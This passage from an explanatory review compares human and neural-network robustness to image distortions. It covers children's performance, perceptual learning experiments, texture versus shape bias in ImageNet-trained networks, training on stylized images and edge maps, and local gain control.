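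Relative scores make the youngest children look somewhat better than they are, because accuracy that starts lower can fall less before reaching chance. Still, in absolute terms these children were more accurate on distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet.

Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images people have seen, counting at most one per eye fixation. At 2.56 fixations a second and about 12 waking hours a day, a five-year-old has made roughly 200 million fixations. By the higher estimates, the two ImageNet networks had processed about as many images as the youngest children had seen, but were 15% to 30% less robust. A model about as robust as 13- to 15-year-olds had processed 7.2 billion images in training, while the teenagers had made at most 779 million fixations.

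These results make it unlikely that robustness builds up slowly through childhood, but they don't rule out that children acquire it from practice before age four. The estimates also count all images, not just distorted ones, so they don't measure exposure to distortion, which matters most here.

### People who practise on clear or noisy displays

Training studies avoid some of this uncertainty, because the experimenter controls what people practise on. Dosher and Lu (2005), in *Perceptual learning in clear displays optimizes perceptual expertise*, trained six people to judge whether a Gabor patch, a small patch of stripes that fade out towards its edges, leaned 8 degrees to the left or right. Three people first practised on clear patches for 22 blocks of 180 trials, then switched to patches covered in Gaussian noise. The other three did the reverse. The researchers measured the faintest stripes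 that each person could judge reliably.

Practice on clear patches improved performance on noisy ones as much as 15 to 25 blocks of direct practice did, while the benefit in the other direction was equivalent to only 0 to 2 blocks.

Dosher and Lu explain this difference with a model that has two sources of noise, one on the screen and one inside the visual system. Leaving out some refinements, a person's ability to tell the two tilts apart is

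$$d'=\frac{\beta c}{\sqrt{a^2N_{\text{screen}}^2+b^2N_{\text{internal}}^2}}$$

Here $c$ is the contrast of the stripes and $\beta$ is how strongly the person responds to them. The factors $a$ and $b$ start at 1, and practice can lower them. Suppose the screen noise is 10 and the internal noise is 1. Halving $b$ lowers the denominator only from 10.05 to 10.01, while halving $a$ lowers it to 5.10 and nearly doubles $d'$. A clear display has no screen noise, so only $b$ matters there. Practice in noise therefore lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ almost unchanged. Practice on clear displays lowers $b$ and apparently $a$ as well, perhaps because people see the stripes well and learn what to look for.

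Networks show only half of this pattern. The 2018 network trained on uniform noise was close to chance on ordinary colour photographs, which fits the lack of transfer from noisy to clear pictures. The other half does not hold, because training on clear photographs did not prepare standard networks for noise.

People don't always fail to transfer learning from noisy to clear displays. In *Perceptual learning of Vernier discrimination transfers from high to zero noise* (2019), people judged whether two parts of a pattern lined up. Practice in noise combined with exposure to a clear pattern gave the best performance on clear displays, and also improved performance in noise. Exposure alone had no effect. This combination is a little like the noise training of Rusak and colleagues, which worked with clean pictures in every batch, but the mechanisms may be unrelated.

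Azulai, Shalev and Mevorach (2024), in *Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli*, repeated the idea with faces. Their 37 participants learned to tell two men apart and were tested on those faces in Gaussian noise. In between, they had three days of one kind of practice, or none:

| Practice | Improvement on faces in noise |
|---|---|
| Faces in noise | 27% |
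| Clear faces | 18% |
| Gabor patches in noise | 5% |
| None | 5% |

Practice on clear faces gave about 70% of the benefit of practice on noisy ones. Practice on striped patches gave no extra benefit, even though the noise was similar. The groups had only nine or ten people each after the researchers removed nine who did not improve early in the experiment. With those nine included, the pattern was similar but only marginally significant in the main analysis.

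Variety in training also helps people, at least with new examples of familiar objects. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, Baeck, Maes and colleagues (2016) trained people to recognize briefly shown objects from either one picture or four. Objects learned from four pictures were easier to recognize in a new picture, and part of the benefit extended to new objects.

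Judging the tilt of a patch or choosing between two faces is much simpler than naming an object from 16 categories. The participants were also adults whose vision was already robust, so a few days of practice could only refine it. None of these experiments trained people on one kind of distortion and tested them on another, so they can't show whether people would pass the test that the 2018 networks failed. They do show that human learning can be narrow. Practice on noisy stripes did not help with noisy faces, just as Jang and Tong found that practice on noisy animals did not help with vehicles. This makes it hard to explain people's robustness as a general noise-removal skill learned quickly from exposure.

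### Reliance on texture

One proposed explanation is that standard networks recognize objects mainly by texture (surface patterns such as fur or elephant skin), while people rely on shape (an object's outline and main contours). Many distortions destroy texture, but shape usually survives. If this explanation is right, a network that learned to use shape should cope better with distortions it has never trained on.

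Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first showed people and networks cue-conflict images. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, and a standard ResNet-50's did so 22.1% of the time.

The researchers then made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. An animal keeps its outline, but the painting's style replaces the texture of its fur, so texture no longer indicates the category. To check this, they used a network that can only combine evidence from squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylized ones, even after training on stylized images.

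A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 on uniform noise, phase noise, low contrast, high-pass filtering and eidolons, and came close to human accuracy, although it was not trained on any of these distortions. It was less accurate than the standard network on blur.

The ImageNet-C results were less favourable. These are errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better, except in the last row, which gives accuracy in percent:

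| Test | Ordinary photographs | Stylized only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 76.1 | 60.2 | 74.6 |

Training on both photographs and stylized pictures reduced errors on 13 of the 15 distortions. Training only on stylized pictures gave the network a strong preference for shape but no improvement on average, partly because accuracy on clean photographs fell by 16 points. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this training hurt performance on blurred images because paintings contain much fine detail and the network came to depend on sharp edges. A network that prefers shape may therefore still have trouble recognizing blurred shapes.

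### Separating shape from stylization

Stylization makes texture useless for recognition, but it also gives the network much more varied training pictures. Either effect could explain the gains. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training on edge maps, black-and-white line drawings of the photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding painting styles.

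They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. Apart from the ordinary network, each trained for 75 epochs on altered pictures and then for 75 more on a mix of altered and ordinary ones. All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean photographs, so that can't explain the differences below. The middle column counts answers that matched the shape in 100 cue-conflict images, and the last gives average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C distortions:

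| Training pictures | Shape answers | Accuracy on distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps chose the shape more often than the one trained on stylized photographs, but it was less accurate on distorted images than the ordinary network. The most accurate network had only a modest preference for shape. Across the six networks, the correlation between how often a network chose the shape and its accuracy on distorted images was −0.04. All four networks trained with stylization were more accurate on these images than the two trained without it.

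Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that the preference for shape is mostly a by-product. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The main result also held with other networks. A ResNet-50 classified 58.0% of distorted pictures correctly after ordinary training, 78.2% after stylized training and 52.2% after training on edge maps.

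This is strong evidence against the claim that any increase in shape preference improves robustness, and Gavrikov and Keuper cite it as a counterexample to a causal link between the two. But an edge map represents shape through thin lines, and pixel noise creates many false edges, so noise may confuse a network that relies on lines especially easily. A network that recognized the overall arrangement of an object's parts might do better.

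*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also casts some doubt on whether standard networks depend on texture. The researchers removed shape, texture or colour cues one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They found that standard convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning small contours, and that modern designs and training methods reduce this reliance. Noise and blur damage small contours as well as texture, so reliance on local detail could explain the early failures even if that detail is mostly contours rather than texture.

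Results from large models are another reason to doubt that robustness requires a human-like preference for shape. Huber and colleagues found that children chose the shape at least 88% of the time, even at ages 4 to 6. None of the models they tested chose the shape as often as people did, yet some models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images were sometimes more accurate than people on noise and eidolons.

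### Gain control in the visual system

Children's early robustness might come partly from the way the brain processes images. In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues suggested one candidate, local gain control, in which the visual system divides each response by the activity around it. A simple version is

$$R=\frac{x-m}{k+s}$$

where $x$ is the brightness at one point, $m$ is the average brightness around it and $s$ is the standard deviation of the surrounding brightness. The small constant $k$ prevents division by zero.

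Reducing an image's contrast to a fraction $c$ multiplies both $x-m$ and $s$ by $c$, so the two changes nearly cancel. If $x-m$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 0.01 at full contrast, $R$ is 0.1/0.21, or about 0.48. At 5% contrast, $R$ is 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, so cutting the contrast to a twentieth only about halves the response. Gain control similarly compensates for a shadow that halves the brightness of a whole region.

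It should help much less with noise, because the division shrinks the noise and the object together. It also cannot restore detail that blur has removed.

There is good evidence that gain control exists in the visual system and benefits human and animal vision, but Geirhos and colleagues left to future research whether it explains the gap between people and networks. Mummadi and colleagues ran a related experiment with normalization layers, which rescale the responses of a network's filters and then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. They adjusted only those amounts and kept the filters unchanged after training on clean photographs. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise, so the filters had evidently picked up enough information to handle these distortions. However, they trained the adjustments on the test distortion itself, whereas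 gain control would adapt to each part of a new picture without training.

Results on contrast and lighting don't favour gain control as the main explanation. In 2018, people's lead over networks on low contrast was small, and in 2017 VGG-16 beat people on the faintest pictures. On the luminance checkerboard, where local adjustment for brightness should help, the best model was far more accurate than people. These are imperfect tests, because strong brightness changes can turn pixels pure black or white, and many modern networks have normalization layers of their own. Still, people's largest leads over early networks were on distortions such as noise, eidolons and rotation, which gain control does little to correct.

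Feedback in the brain may matter most for recognizing partly hidden objects. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that a visual mask meant to interrupt this feedback impaired recognition only when part of the object was covered.

Huber and colleagues list other possible reasons why children need so few images, including continuous video-like input, information from touch, inborn assumptions about how objects behave, and memory replay during sleep. Their experiments tested none of these.

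### Predictions and results

In the table, "past exposure" means the strict claim that handling each distortion requires practice with that distortion. "Later" refers to networks trained first on ImageNet and then on Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise training helped them with salt-and-pepper or impulse noise.

| Explanation | Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise | Blur and noise | Web-trained models |
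|---|---|---|---|
| Past exposure | No transfer: held in 2018, failed later | No transfer: held after short training, failed after long training | Poor on unfamiliar distortions: failed for the best models |
| Reliance on texture | Transfer, since shape survives both: failed in 2018, held later | Transfer: mixed results | Human-like preference for shape: failed |
| Local gain control | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | People stay ahead on contrast and lighting: failed |
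| Similarity | Transfer if the network responds alike to both: not measured at the 2018 strengths | Little transfer: held after short training, mixed after long training | Better on distortions like those online: partly held |
| Spatial frequency | Transfer, since the spectra match: failed in 2018, held later | Transfer: mixed results | Narrower bands give higher accuracy: weak correlation |

Most of the mixed results come from differences in training. The texture and frequency explanations both predict transfer between the two noises, but neither explains why transfer failed in networks trained from random weights in 2018 and succeeded in pretrained ones. The similarity explanation might account for this difference, because similarity depends on how a particular network responds to each distortion. A pretrained network may respond to the two noises more similarly than a network trained from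 the start on only one of them. Measuring how the 2018 networks respond to each noise would test this.

The exposure and similarity explanations are compatible if practice with one distortion also helps with others that resemble it. This looser account also fits Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion, since more varied training pictures are more likely to include something similar to a new distortion. It competes with the claim that Stylized-ImageNet worked by teaching networks to use shape.

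The texture and frequency explanations overlap because texture is mostly fine detail. Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks relied on lower frequencies and also chose the shape more often. The explanations are still distinct, since the network trained on stylized pictures preferred shape but did worse on blur, probably because it found shapes by their sharp edges.

Gain control is compatible with all of these results, since it mainly concerns contrast and lighting. Only the idea that people need many years of practice is hard to reconcile with children's early robustness. That robustness could come from built-in processing, fast learning before the age of four, or both. Huber and colleagues could not separate these possibilities because their youngest participants were four.
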